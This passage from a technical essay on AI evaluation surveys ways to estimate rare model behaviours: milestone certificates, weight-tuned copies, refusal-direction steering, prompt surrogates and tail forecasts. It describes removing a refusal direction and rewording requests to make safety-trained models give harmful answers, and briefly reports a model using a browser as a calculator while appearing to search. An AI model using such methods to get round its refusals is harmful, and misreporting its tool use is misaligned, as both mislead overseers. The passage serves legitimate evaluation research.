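The third condition cannot be weakened to require only that the measured probabilities be right on average, as a small counterexample from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues shows. A task has two milestones, and the agent gets two attempts and keeps its progress. A hidden coin flip at the start of each campaign comes up heads with probability r. Every attempt in the campaign succeeds if the coin is heads and fails if it is tails.

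An evaluator who starts a fresh campaign at either milestone correctly measures a success probability of r. Multiplying the two measurements gives r² for the two-step task, but the agent completes it with probability r, because the same coin gets it past both milestones. If r is 1%, the product is one in 10,000, while the actual probability is one in 100. The third condition fails here because, once the agent has passed the first milestone, its next attempt is certain to succeed.

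An unknown configuration can play the part of the coin. People usually choose a prompt and a scaffold once and then keep them for the whole campaign, so every attempt shares whatever advantage the choice brings. Let a share w of users have a configuration B that passes each milestone with probability q, and let everyone else have a configuration A that always fails. For a four-milestone task, the chance that a randomly chosen user's complete trial succeeds is

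w × q⁴.

The average success rate at each milestone is wq, and the product of the four averages is

(wq)⁴ = w⁴ × q⁴,

which is too small by a factor of 1/w³. If one user in a hundred has configuration B and q is 70%, the true probability is about one in 416, while the product is one in 416 million.

Forty failures would be unsurprising in this situation. If the evaluators drew a user's configuration anew for each run, there would be about a 75% chance that all forty failed. If they used configuration A throughout, as someone with one standard scaffold would, all forty would certainly fail, and the runs would provide no information about B.

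The third condition rules this out by counting the configuration as part of the history. The cap for each milestone then has to cover configuration B too, so it must be at least 70%, which is too high for the certificate to be useful. In the terms used for whole tasks, each cap has to be a best-configuration probability. The milestone method divides the task into easier pieces, but someone still has to find or bound that probability for every piece.

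An ordinary change in configuration can greatly change how often an agent reaches a milestone. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built security tasks with checkpoints. In one task, the agent had to find a value on a network and use it later. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value in 57 of 87 runs when it received an irrelevant message early on. In the same 87 environments, it found the value in 83 runs when the message instead identified which services were websites and which one was for remote login. This message did not include the value or its location. Across all conditions, 205 of the 210 runs that found the value went on to finish the task.

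The researchers then repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The helpful message had the opposite effect on this model, and finding the value no longer reliably predicted success. A milestone that nearly determines whether one model succeeds may therefore matter much less for its successor, so the evaluators' choice of milestones can become outdated.

### What remains without the third condition

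In software engineering, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, derived an upper limit on a whole system's probability of failure from failure-free tests of its parts. If the system fails only when every part fails, and the failures may depend on each other in any way, such as through a shared cause, testing the parts separately gives no better bound than testing the whole system.

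Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that an agent's task has the same logical structure, with passed milestones in place of failed parts. For forty failures at 97.5% confidence, Bishop and Povyakalo's formula gives an upper limit of about 9% on the probability of passing all four milestones in one trial. Forty failed complete trials would give roughly the same limit, so the factor of 1,500 disappears. Even the 9% limit holds only if the evaluators' runs represent the campaigns they are meant to describe.

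Suppose that the three conditions hold, that the evaluators fixed the number of runs in advance, and that each run at a milestone was an independent draw with the same success probability. If the true probabilities made the completion risk higher than 1% for the stated budget and reset rule, all forty runs would have failed less than 2.5% of the time. The certificate's bound holds for a finite budget and doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation. It also covers agents whose behaviour changes during the campaign, provided no history raises their success probabilities above the caps.

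It also applies only to the two models that the evaluators ran, because the weights are part of the configuration. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on broadly similar work, replicating published AI research, and found a best average score of 21.0%. By August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen listed scores between 80.3% and 93.0% on that benchmark for four leading models. These scores measure how much of a replication an agent gets right, so they are not success probabilities for "Implement paper", but given how much they have risen, the Gemini 1.0 result should not be applied to a current model.

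## Estimating a one-in-a-billion output by altering the model

Evaluators who have a model's weights can estimate a very small probability without dividing the task into milestones. Yang and colleagues do this with a method they call Iterative Unalignment. They train a copy of the model until it produces the rare output often, then use importance sampling to convert the copy's results into a probability for the original. In tests on short texts, they estimated probabilities down to about one in a billion.

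The estimate applies only to the original model. But to make it, the evaluators adjust that model's weights, which leaves them with a second model that may produce the same "practically impossible" output in a quarter of its runs.

### Training the copy

The prompt is fixed, so all the randomness comes from the sampler. In a typical test, the prompt is "Once upon a time" and the event is that a certain rare word appears in the next fifty tokens. The evaluators want to estimate the probability of this event under the original model, called the base model.

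Training is hard to start with a reward for success. An event that happens once in a billion runs will not occur in a practical number of runs, so the reward would give the copy no feedback. Yang and colleagues therefore use a surrogate, a quantity that training can increase before the event has ever happened. For a target word, the surrogate is the logarithm of the probability the copy assigns to that word, averaged over every step of the text. The copy assigns some probability to every word at every step, so each run provides feedback even if the target word never appears.

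Increasing only the surrogate would make the estimate unreliable, because the copy might learn to use the word in one stock sentence when the base model would use it in thousands of different ones. Suppose the base model can produce an event by two routes, each with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷, for a total of one in a million. If the copy takes the first route half the time and the second once in a billion runs, almost every estimate will be half the true value. The estimate is still correct on average, but only because each run that takes the second route counts as 500 successes.

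An ideal copy would multiply the probability of every successful output by the same factor. To stay closer to this ideal, the training includes a penalty, or regulariser, for moving away from the base model. If the base model gives an output y the probability f(y) and the copy gives it g(y), the penalty is based on

KL(g‖f) = the average of ln(g(y)/f(y)) over outputs y from the copy.

This is the KL divergence of the copy from the base model. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the copy favours outputs that the base model would rarely produce. It is measured in nats, or in bits if the logarithm is base 2.

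The whole procedure has four steps:

1. The copy generates 128 outputs.
2. The training software adjusts the copy's weights to raise the surrogate minus a multiple of the penalty.
3. It then checks how unequal the ratios f(y)/g(y) are. If a few outputs dominate, it strengthens the penalty for the next round, and otherwise it relaxes it.
4. After 300 rounds the evaluators freeze the copy, draw fresh outputs and reweight the successes by f(y)/g(y), as in any importance sampling.

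Step 3 can use only outputs that the copy has produced. If the copy misses one of the ways the base model can produce the event, the ratios may look well balanced even though the estimate is far too low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their diagnostic cannot confirm that the copy covers all of these ways.

### Results on words with known probabilities

Checking such a method by plain sampling is impractical, because at one in a billion, Yang and colleagues would have needed about 100 billion runs for a standard error of 10%. They instead chose events whose probabilities can be estimated from far fewer runs. At each step of an ordinary run, the base model gives the target word a probability, even if the word isn't drawn. Adding up these probabilities until the word first appears gives an unbiased estimate, and about a million ordinary runs were enough to estimate the probabilities of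 the rarest words to within roughly 1%.

The experiments covered 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Of these events, 246 required a single token to appear, ten required a combination of three tokens, and 63 required the text to exceed a threshold on a simple profanity score.

For five tokens, they published how often the altered copy of GPT-2 Small produced the event in ten-token outputs:

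| Target token | Probability under the base model | Estimate | Frequency under the altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 62% |
| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 17% |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 31% |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 35% |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 26% |

The base model writes "soDeliveryDate" about once in 69 million outputs, and the altered copy writes it about once in four. In 128 outputs from the copy, the evaluators can expect about 34 successes, each counted as about 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ of a success. Dividing the weighted total by 128 estimates the base model's probability.

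The method of Dorman and colleagues found no successes for the three rarest of the same five tokens, though it used 1.38 times the computing budget. It repeatedly edits outputs instead of training a copy of the model, and small edits seldom lead to such isolated events.

Yang and colleagues compared how much computation each method needs for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. For fifty-token outputs and probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 outputs from the trained copy, and plain sampling about 92 million from the base model. On one processor, Iterative Unalignment would take 37 minutes, including training the copy, and plain sampling 25 days, which makes Iterative Unalignment about 950 times faster. In this range of probabilities, the average speedup on GPT-2 Small was above 800-fold at every text length and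 level of accuracy they plotted.

The estimates were rough because they used only 128 outputs after training. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. If the estimate was one in 100 million, the true probability could be anywhere from one in seven million to one in 1.5 billion. The estimates are still useful, because 128 samples from the unaltered model would almost certainly contain no successes and would give an upper bound of only about 2%.

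The gains shrank as the events became more complex. After accounting for training, the largest gain was 35-fold when three words had to appear in a given order and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. For combinations that occurred a few times in a thousand, training the copy took far more computation than it saved.

### Steering a model towards harmful answers

Probabilities of harmful answers matter more than probabilities of odd words, but they are harder to check. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a safety-trained model gives a harmful answer to a fixed request in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, but not its weights.

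They ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between its average activations on the two sets. They call the direction of this difference the refusal direction. Partly removing it from the activations makes the model more likely to comply. They could keep the steered model closer to the original by mixing the two models' next-token probabilities or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. They tuned these settings on a tenth of the requests, then sampled from the steered model and reweighted as usual.

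On 313 harmful requests and five models, estimates from 1,000 steered samples generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 plain ones. Across the tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 steered samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

The agreement is weak evidence at the low end of that range. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000, 10,000 plain samples contain one on average and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues note that their reference values are noisy for very rare answers, and they left requests with no plain-sampling successes out of the comparison. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, their method gave a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², which plain sampling could not realistically confirm. Yang and colleagues have far better reference values, but for events of little practical concern.

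Steering also makes the event much more common in some cases than in others. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, reran Angell and colleagues' method to compare it with their own. In a test on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the base model produced toxic continuations about once in 80,000 runs, while the altered model produced them in 45% of samples. On Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers in the "illegal goods" category rose only from 0.25% to 0.39%, and the resulting estimate was more than twice the reference value. These results may understate what careful tuning can do, because the team had a competing method and ran only five repetitions on the larger model.

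Liu and colleagues' own method is a form of splitting, so it samples only from the unaltered model. For the toxic stories, its better versions gave average estimates within about 5% of the reference value. An evaluator can therefore estimate the tiny probability without building a model in which the event is common. Mathematically, though, any event with a probability above zero has a nearby distribution in which it is common, and we can calculate how near that distribution is.

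### The least divergence that makes a rare event common

Suppose an event has probability p under the base distribution f and probability q under an altered distribution g. Any successful output y satisfies

g(y) = q × g(y | success) and f(y) = p × f(y | success),

where the vertical bar means "given". Its log ratio is therefore

ln(g(y)/f(y)) = ln(q/p) + ln(g(y | success)/f(y | success)).

For a failed output, the same equation holds with 1 − q and 1 − p in place of q and p. Successes make up a share q of the altered model's outputs and failures a share 1 − q, so averaging over all outputs gives

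KL(g‖f) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + q D₁ + (1 − q) D₀.

D₁ measures how much the alteration changed the mix of successful outputs, and D₀ how much it changed the mix of failures. Yang and colleagues use the same decomposition to explain their penalty. D₁ and D₀ are themselves KL divergences, so neither can be negative, and the least divergence that raises the event from p to q is

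q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

An alteration achieves this minimum if it multiplies the probability of every successful output by q/p and the probability of every failed output by (1 − q)/(1 − p).

The same lower bound follows from the data-processing inequality, which *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) describes as the principle that transforming data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Here the transformation replaces each output with a pass or a fail. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (2026) shows that this approach is optimal for bounding an event's probability under one distribution, given its probability under another and a divergence between them.

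For p = 0.000001 and q = 0.5, the formula gives

0.5 × ln(500,000) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.999999) = 6.56 − 0.35 = 6.2 nats,

or 9.0 bits. For p = one in a billion and q = 0.5, it gives 10.02 − 0.35 = 9.7 nats, or 14 bits. An event that is a thousand times rarer thus takes only another 3.5 nats to bring up to even odds. Smaller increases are much cheaper:

| Raised to | From one in a million | From one in a billion |
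|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 nats | 0.15 nats |
| 10% | 1.1 nats | 1.7 nats |
| 50% | 6.2 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 100% | 13.8 nats | 20.7 nats |

The last row is ln(1/p), the smallest divergence from the original model that makes the event certain. Keeping the successful outputs in their original proportions and discarding everything else achieves this minimum. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) gives the same value for a distribution conditioned on a rare event. For an event that starts at one in a million, the divergence is 19.9 bits, which matches the twenty bits that revealed the hidden string in the earlier example.

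For "soDeliveryDate", the trained copy must be at least 4.2 nats from GPT-2 Small, and is probably farther because its ratios were not perfectly even.

The divergence of a whole output is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so these distances become very small per token when spread over a long run. An alteration that spreads 9.7 nats evenly over 50 tokens changes each next-token distribution by 0.19 nats. Over an agent's run of 10,000 tokens, the change would be 0.001 nats per token, and comparing the two models one token at a time might show almost no difference.

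### What a limit on divergence would guarantee

The formula can also convert a limit on divergence into an upper bound on q. Suppose evaluators have measured p and can show that a new configuration's distribution over runs has a divergence of at most r nats from the tested one. Then the new configuration's success probability q can be no larger than the value at which the formula's minimum divergence equals r.

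Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove a simpler version. The sum q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) never falls below −ln 2, and the remaining term, −(1 − q) ln(1 − p), is never negative. The minimum cost is therefore at least q ln(1/p) − ln 2, which gives the ceiling

q ≤ (r + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

With a budget of one nat and p = one in a million, q is at most 1.693/13.8, or about 12%. Solving the exact formula numerically lowers this bound to 9.5%. If p is one in a billion, the two bounds are about 8% and 5.9%. Making the measured probability a thousand times smaller therefore lowers either bound by less than half.

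The simple version is too loose to be useful for small budgets. Even with r = 0, it gives an upper bound of 5% when p is one in a million, although the true maximum is p. The exact formula is tighter but still permits large relative increases. With a budget of 0.01 nats, a probability of one in a million can rise to about 0.16%, a factor of roughly 1,600. To guarantee that the probability rises at most tenfold, evaluators would have to show that the divergence is below about 0.000014 nats.

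In the earlier example of finding a flaw in a program, configuration A succeeded once in a million runs, and configuration B, with a debugger and a longer budget, succeeded 30% of the time. Two distributions with these success rates must diverge by at least 3.5 nats, so a proven limit of 3 nats would have ruled out B's success rate without running B. No such limit could hold between A and B, however, and it is hard to see how anyone would prove one for a new scaffold in general. The divergence is infinite whenever the new configuration can produce a run that was impossible under the old one, such as when a new tool adds its own text to the record.

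### Reaching the nearby distribution

The figure of 6.2 nats is a minimum, and there may be no prompt, scaffold or set of weights that achieves it. Suppose one model writes a certain word once in a million runs, and another guesses a hidden string of twenty binary digits about equally often. Raising either success rate to 50% requires a divergence of at least 6.2 nats from the original model. Anyone with access to the weights can train the first model to write the word, but training the second to write the string also requires knowing the string or being able to get information about it. If a checker is available, running the base model until it succeeds will produce successful outputs in the same relative proportions as the base model does, but each success still takes a million runs on average.

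Most of Yang and colleagues' tests resemble the first model. Their surrogate names the target word, so training puts the answer into the copy's weights, much as a prompt can contain a solution. The copy's 26% success rate on "soDeliveryDate" is therefore poor evidence of hidden ability. For a skilled task, such as finding an unknown flaw in a program, an evaluator without the solution could not write an equally direct surrogate.

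Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding a necessary condition instead. If the event is that an agent gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command, the surrogate could be rewarded for the delete command alone. They didn't test an agent like this. In a preliminary test on words, they used a copy trained to write "connect" to estimate the probability of events that also required other words, or allowed them as alternatives. The error was smallest for "connect" alone and grew as the event became less similar to it.

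Angell and colleagues' steering is more informative about what a model can do, because the refusal direction comes from a general contrast between harmful and harmless instructions and does not contain the answer to any particular request. If a steered model gives specific, correct help, most of the content must have come from what the model already knew. The low probability of that help under the original model then mostly reflects its tendency to refuse rather than a lack of knowledge. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on chosen examples, can reveal existing skills in a similar way.

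Both teams worked with small models and short outputs. Yang and colleagues tested models that are tiny by current standards and generated at most fifty tokens. Even at ten tokens, estimating events of similar rarity took about 1,400 samples for Gemma-2, compared with 350 for GPT-2 Small. Angell and colleagues used single questions and models that do not reason at length before answering.

Longer runs make the reweighting harder because f(y)/g(y) is a product with one factor for each token. Suppose the logarithm of each factor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical deviation then changes the product by a factor of about two over fifty tokens and about 22,000 over 10,000 tokens. At the longer length, a few runs would dominate the estimate. A well-designed copy might keep the factors much steadier among successful runs, but neither team has shown this for an agent's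 work.

Finally, training or steering a copy requires the model's weights. Outside evaluators who can only send prompts to a company's servers cannot use either method as published, although Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions might need only the output probabilities and the ability to write the start of the model's answer. Ordinary users with the same access cannot alter the weights either, so a claim about what they can get from the model may reasonably exclude altered copies from its elicitation set. Once a developer releases the weights, anyone with enough computing power can alter them, so the elicitation set has to include altered copies.

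## One model measured over different distributions of prompts

The rare outputs in the previous section came from one fixed prompt, and the sampler supplied the randomness. Evaluators can also do the reverse: they draw the prompt at random and keep the rest of the configuration fixed. If D(x) is the share of prompt x in the distribution they draw from, and p(x) is the chance that the model shows a certain behaviour when given x, they estimate

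p̄(D) = Σ D(x) p(x).

When only the prompt varies, the average probability p̄(Q) becomes p̄(D), where D is the distribution of prompts. At temperature zero, the model always picks its most likely token, so each p(x) is 0 or 1 and p̄(D) is the share of prompts drawn from D that trigger the behaviour. D serves as an operational profile, but evaluators often don't know what people will type, so they have to construct one.

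### A distribution built from a second model

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) built D from a second language model, called the surrogate. Their method, RareTrap, estimates how often a model gives runaway answers, which are at least 20,000 tokens long or almost entirely repetition.

Language models represent each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers from a standard normal distribution and uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 points spread out roughly like the surrogate model's embeddings. RareTrap then replaces each point with the token whose embedding is nearest, and the 40 tokens become the prompt. The tested model receives only that text. The open-weight models in the study ran at temperature zero, so the 200 numbers were the only source of randomness for them.

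The estimate comes from splitting. In a test of Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 with Alibaba's small Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the longest tenth of the answers to 1,000 prompts were at least 637 tokens long. RareTrap kept the 100 prompts that produced them and made small random changes to the numbers behind them, rejecting any change that brought the answer below 637 tokens, until it had 1,000 prompts again. The longest tenth of the new answers were at least 1,267 tokens long. After another round, about 93% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.93%, and it took 2,800 answers. In four cases where Eshra and colleagues also used plain sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within its 95% interval.

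When they used Nemotron-Nano's own embeddings to construct the prompts, the estimate for the same model was 54.5%. Other pairs of surrogates gave these results:

| Tested model | Behaviour | One surrogate | Another surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | long answer | 54.5% (itself) | 0.93% (Qwen3-0.6B) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | long answer | 30.5% (itself) | 1.8% (Qwen3-0.6B) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | long answer | 1.9% (itself) | 9.0% (Qwen3-0.6B) |
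| Qwen3-14B | long answer | 0.33% (itself) | 0.39% (Qwen3-0.6B) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | repetition | 5.0% (Qwen3-0.6B) | 0.09% (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | long answer | 0.13% (Qwen3-0.6B) | 0.67% (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | repetition | 5.7% (Qwen3-0.6B) | 0.61% (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |

No surrogate is a harsher test in every respect. For Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, switching surrogates made long answers five times as common and repetition one-ninth as common. The two estimates for Qwen3-14B are close, perhaps because it shares a vocabulary with Qwen3-0.6B.

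The median answer also depends on the formula. It fell from the cap of 20,003 tokens to 592 when the team switched to a simpler formula that ignored how the embeddings are spread out. The team used Nemotron-Nano's own vocabulary and the same 100 random draws for both formulas.

Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures are "controlled reference measures" and do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. They write that changing the surrogate changes the quantity being measured, so they recommend fixing one surrogate when comparing models. This seems sensible, though the comparison then holds only for that surrogate's prompts. They also write that a well-aligned model should keep severe behaviour rare under every such distribution. This claim concerns the maximum rate of severe behaviour across all such distributions, and two surrogates per model are a small sample of those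 distributions.

### Wide distributions and single triggers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, brought this setting, in which inputs are random and the output is deterministic, from image classifiers to language models. They used eight input distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish text, and drew each token independently. For each distribution, they estimated how often a tiny model of one, two or four layers would output a given token. The probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. To get reference values, they ran each model on about four billion inputs.

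They wanted such estimates because an input that is rare in testing may be common in use, especially if someone deliberately chooses it. One suggestion was to test on a distribution W wide enough to give every possible input some probability. As with a changed operational profile, the deployment probability is then at most ρ × p̄(W), where ρ is the largest ratio of any prompt's share in deployment to its share in W.

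Unfortunately, ρ can be enormous. Suppose W draws 40 tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000. Each prompt then has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸⁸, so ρ is about 10¹⁸⁸ for a user who always sends the same prompt. To rule out even one triggering prompt, evaluators would have to show that p̄(W) is below 10⁻¹⁸⁸.

Wu and Hilton's most accurate methods are forms of importance sampling that search for triggering inputs and then reweight them. Wu and Hilton point out that any method of red-teaming (searching for inputs that make a model fail) can be used this way if the weights can be computed. Finding one trigger is enough for an attacker, but the estimator multiplies that trigger by its tiny probability under D. If the search finds no triggers, the estimate is zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that this often happens for the rarest targets, so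 an estimate of zero may only mean that the search failed.

Finding an input that triggers a behavior can also be infeasible even when the behavior's probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. We can estimate the chance of a particular output by treating the hash as random, but we can't feasibly find an input that produces it. The size of p̄(D) therefore doesn't determine how hard a trigger is to find.

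### Four risk figures from one set of prompts

When the sampler adds randomness of its own, p(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and there are several ways to summarise it over many prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define four quantities:

- The elicitation probability of a prompt x is p(x), the chance that one sampled answer to x shows the behaviour.
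- The worst-query risk of n prompts is the largest p(x) among them.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose p(x) exceeds a chosen threshold.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of the n prompts once. It equals 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

Suppose users send 100,000 prompts. One of them has an elicitation probability of 2%, and each of the others has a probability of one in 20,000. The worst-query risk is 2%, the behaviour frequency with a threshold of 50% is zero, and the aggregate risk is 99.3%. A developer could truthfully report any of these figures.

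In a second set of 100,000 prompts, five always produce the behaviour and the others never do. The average is the same to the nearest thousandth of a percent, but the worst-query risk is fifty times higher:

| | Risk spread over all prompts | Risk in five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| Worst-query risk | 2% | 100% |
| Behaviour frequency (above 50%) | 0 | 0.005% |
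| Aggregate risk | 99.3% | 100% |

Jones and colleagues saw the pattern in the left-hand column in their own tests, where the aggregate risk could be high even when no single prompt had a high elicitation probability.

### Extending the tail

They mainly aimed to forecast these quantities for far more prompts than a developer can test. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or very small values, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls along a straight line once ψ is high enough. Their Gumbel-tail method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it to higher scores.

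A straight line on this scale means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the best prompt in 100 typically has p = 10⁻⁶ and the best in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. Shrinking it by the same factor again gives 2.67 for the best prompt in 10,000, or a probability of about 0.2%, and then 1.78 for the best in 100,000, or about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts in which no prompt succeeded more than once in 10,000 tries would therefore lead to a forecast of 1.7% for the best prompt in 100,000.

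Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly computed the probability of one specific harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the errors must have been very large.

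The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. In these experiments they did, because one language model wrote all the prompts for a substance from the same instruction. Jones and colleagues state that they did not study users who adapt their prompts to the model's answers.

### A kind of prompt that the test set lacks

The forecast can be wrong on real prompts even when the distribution doesn't change. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the forecast to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The elicitation probability was the chance that a model's answer began with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was lower than the actual worst case.

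One reason such forecasts fail is that a test set can miss a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment. If one prompt in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test set of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million will contain about a hundred. If the test set contains none, the line fitted to its scores describes only the ordinary prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, for a large enough deployment, the test and deployment distributions can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while their worst-case scores are arbitrarily far apart. In their construction, deployment includes an extra kind of prompt with a share of 2/n, where n is the number of deployment prompts. With a million prompts, this changes any average by at most two in a million, but there is an 86% chance that at least one prompt is of the new kind. By the formula in the previous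 section, a limit on KL divergence constrains the probability of a given event, but it does not constrain the maximum over a large sample.

A limit on ratios is more useful here. If the evaluators can show that high-scoring prompts are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in the test, they can compensate by forecasting for ρ × n prompts instead of n. To show this, they need to know something about the high-scoring prompts, which the test set may lack.

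### The same failure rate with twice as many failing prompts

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, compared how an average and a count of failing prompts change as testing continues. They ran two small models on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, with five answers per prompt in one run and 150 in another. An automated judge labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

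| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts seen to fail, 5 answers | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts seen to fail, 150 answers | 1,554 | 290 |

The average hardly moved because each answer is an unbiased draw, no matter how many answers each prompt gets. Finding out which prompts can fail takes more answers per prompt. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 10% chance of failing at least once in five answers and a 95% chance in 150.

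The larger counts may include false alarms. One of the researchers also labelled 200 answers and agreed with 81% of the judge's "unsafe" labels on them. If a judge mislabelled one safe answer in 1,000, a prompt whose answers were all safe would have a 14% chance of at least one false alarm in 150 answers, but the rate of unsafe answers would barely change.

Some of the hidden failures were predictable. Broadwater and Broadwater ranked the prompts that had not failed in the first five answers, using a model trained on the wording of the prompts and on which other prompts had failed. For Qwen, the top tenth of the ranking contained 25% of the failures that appeared later. Someone looking for a prompt that produces a failure can therefore do better than drawing at random.

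### Rewording a request

The wording of a request can greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues estimated this probability at 5 × 10⁻¹² when Phi-4 was asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. They had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of this request and of 308 others, without trying to get around any safeguards. One of the 25 raised the estimate for Phi-4 to 0.0015, about 300 million times higher. By the formula in the previous section, this increase requires a divergence of only about 0.03 nats between the two distributions of answers. For a request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective rewording raised the estimate from about one in a million to 19%.

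These are the best of 25 rewordings for requests picked at random, so they show what a small search can find, not what a typical rewording does. Angell and colleagues used plain sampling to check some of the wordings with the highest estimates, and harmful answers did appear sooner.

They also used the probabilities on 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case on the other 70%, with good results. They split the rewordings at random, so wordings of the same request could be in both sets, which makes this an easy test of the shared-distribution assumption.

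Sensitivity to wording also affects harmless tasks, and it persists in the strongest current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 136 families of simple tasks, such as counting objects in a picture or following a formatting rule. The four versions in each family differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. The top five models solved 96% to 98% of the prompts on a single try, and each solved at least one version in essentially every family. But when a family counted as solved only if all 16 runs succeeded, four for each version, their average score was 85.8%.

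For the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, almost all the variation came from the prompt. It scored 97.8% with one try per prompt and 97.9% when any success in four tries counted. Retrying a failed prompt rarely worked, but using another version of the prompt from the same family usually did.

Failing one version only weakly predicted failing the others. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed all 16 runs in 80.5% of families, and would have done so in 77.4% if failures on different versions had been independent. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 tested models failed the same version, which had 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three versions together had 11 failures in 324 runs. An evaluator who used only the hard version might have concluded that most current models lack the skill.

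Kelly and colleagues kept a reworded version only if at least one of seven models had failed it at least once, so their scores overstate how often an arbitrary rewording causes a model to fail. This selection matters less for the weak relationship between versions of the same task, since every version had to pass the same kind of filter.

### Average users and users who search

The average over users is still the right number for many decisions. If a million people each send one prompt, the expected number of bad answers is a million times p̄(D), however the risk is spread across the prompts. A company needs this figure to predict how many complaints it will get, or whether a new model will mislead its users more often than the old one.

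OpenAI now forecasts such averages before a release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. They counted how often the answers showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale, and most were within a factor of two to five of them.

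For GPT-5.4, the method had no overall advantage over assuming that each rate would stay where it was for the previous model, but it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times. The worst forecast was 21 times too low. It predicted that the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, and the observed rate was 35.2. The team traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real software environment. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the old prompts represented the new ones well in this case.

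Williams and colleagues describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled. They expect a simulation of a million conversations to miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. They also left out traffic through OpenAI's API, which someone automating a search for prompts would probably use.

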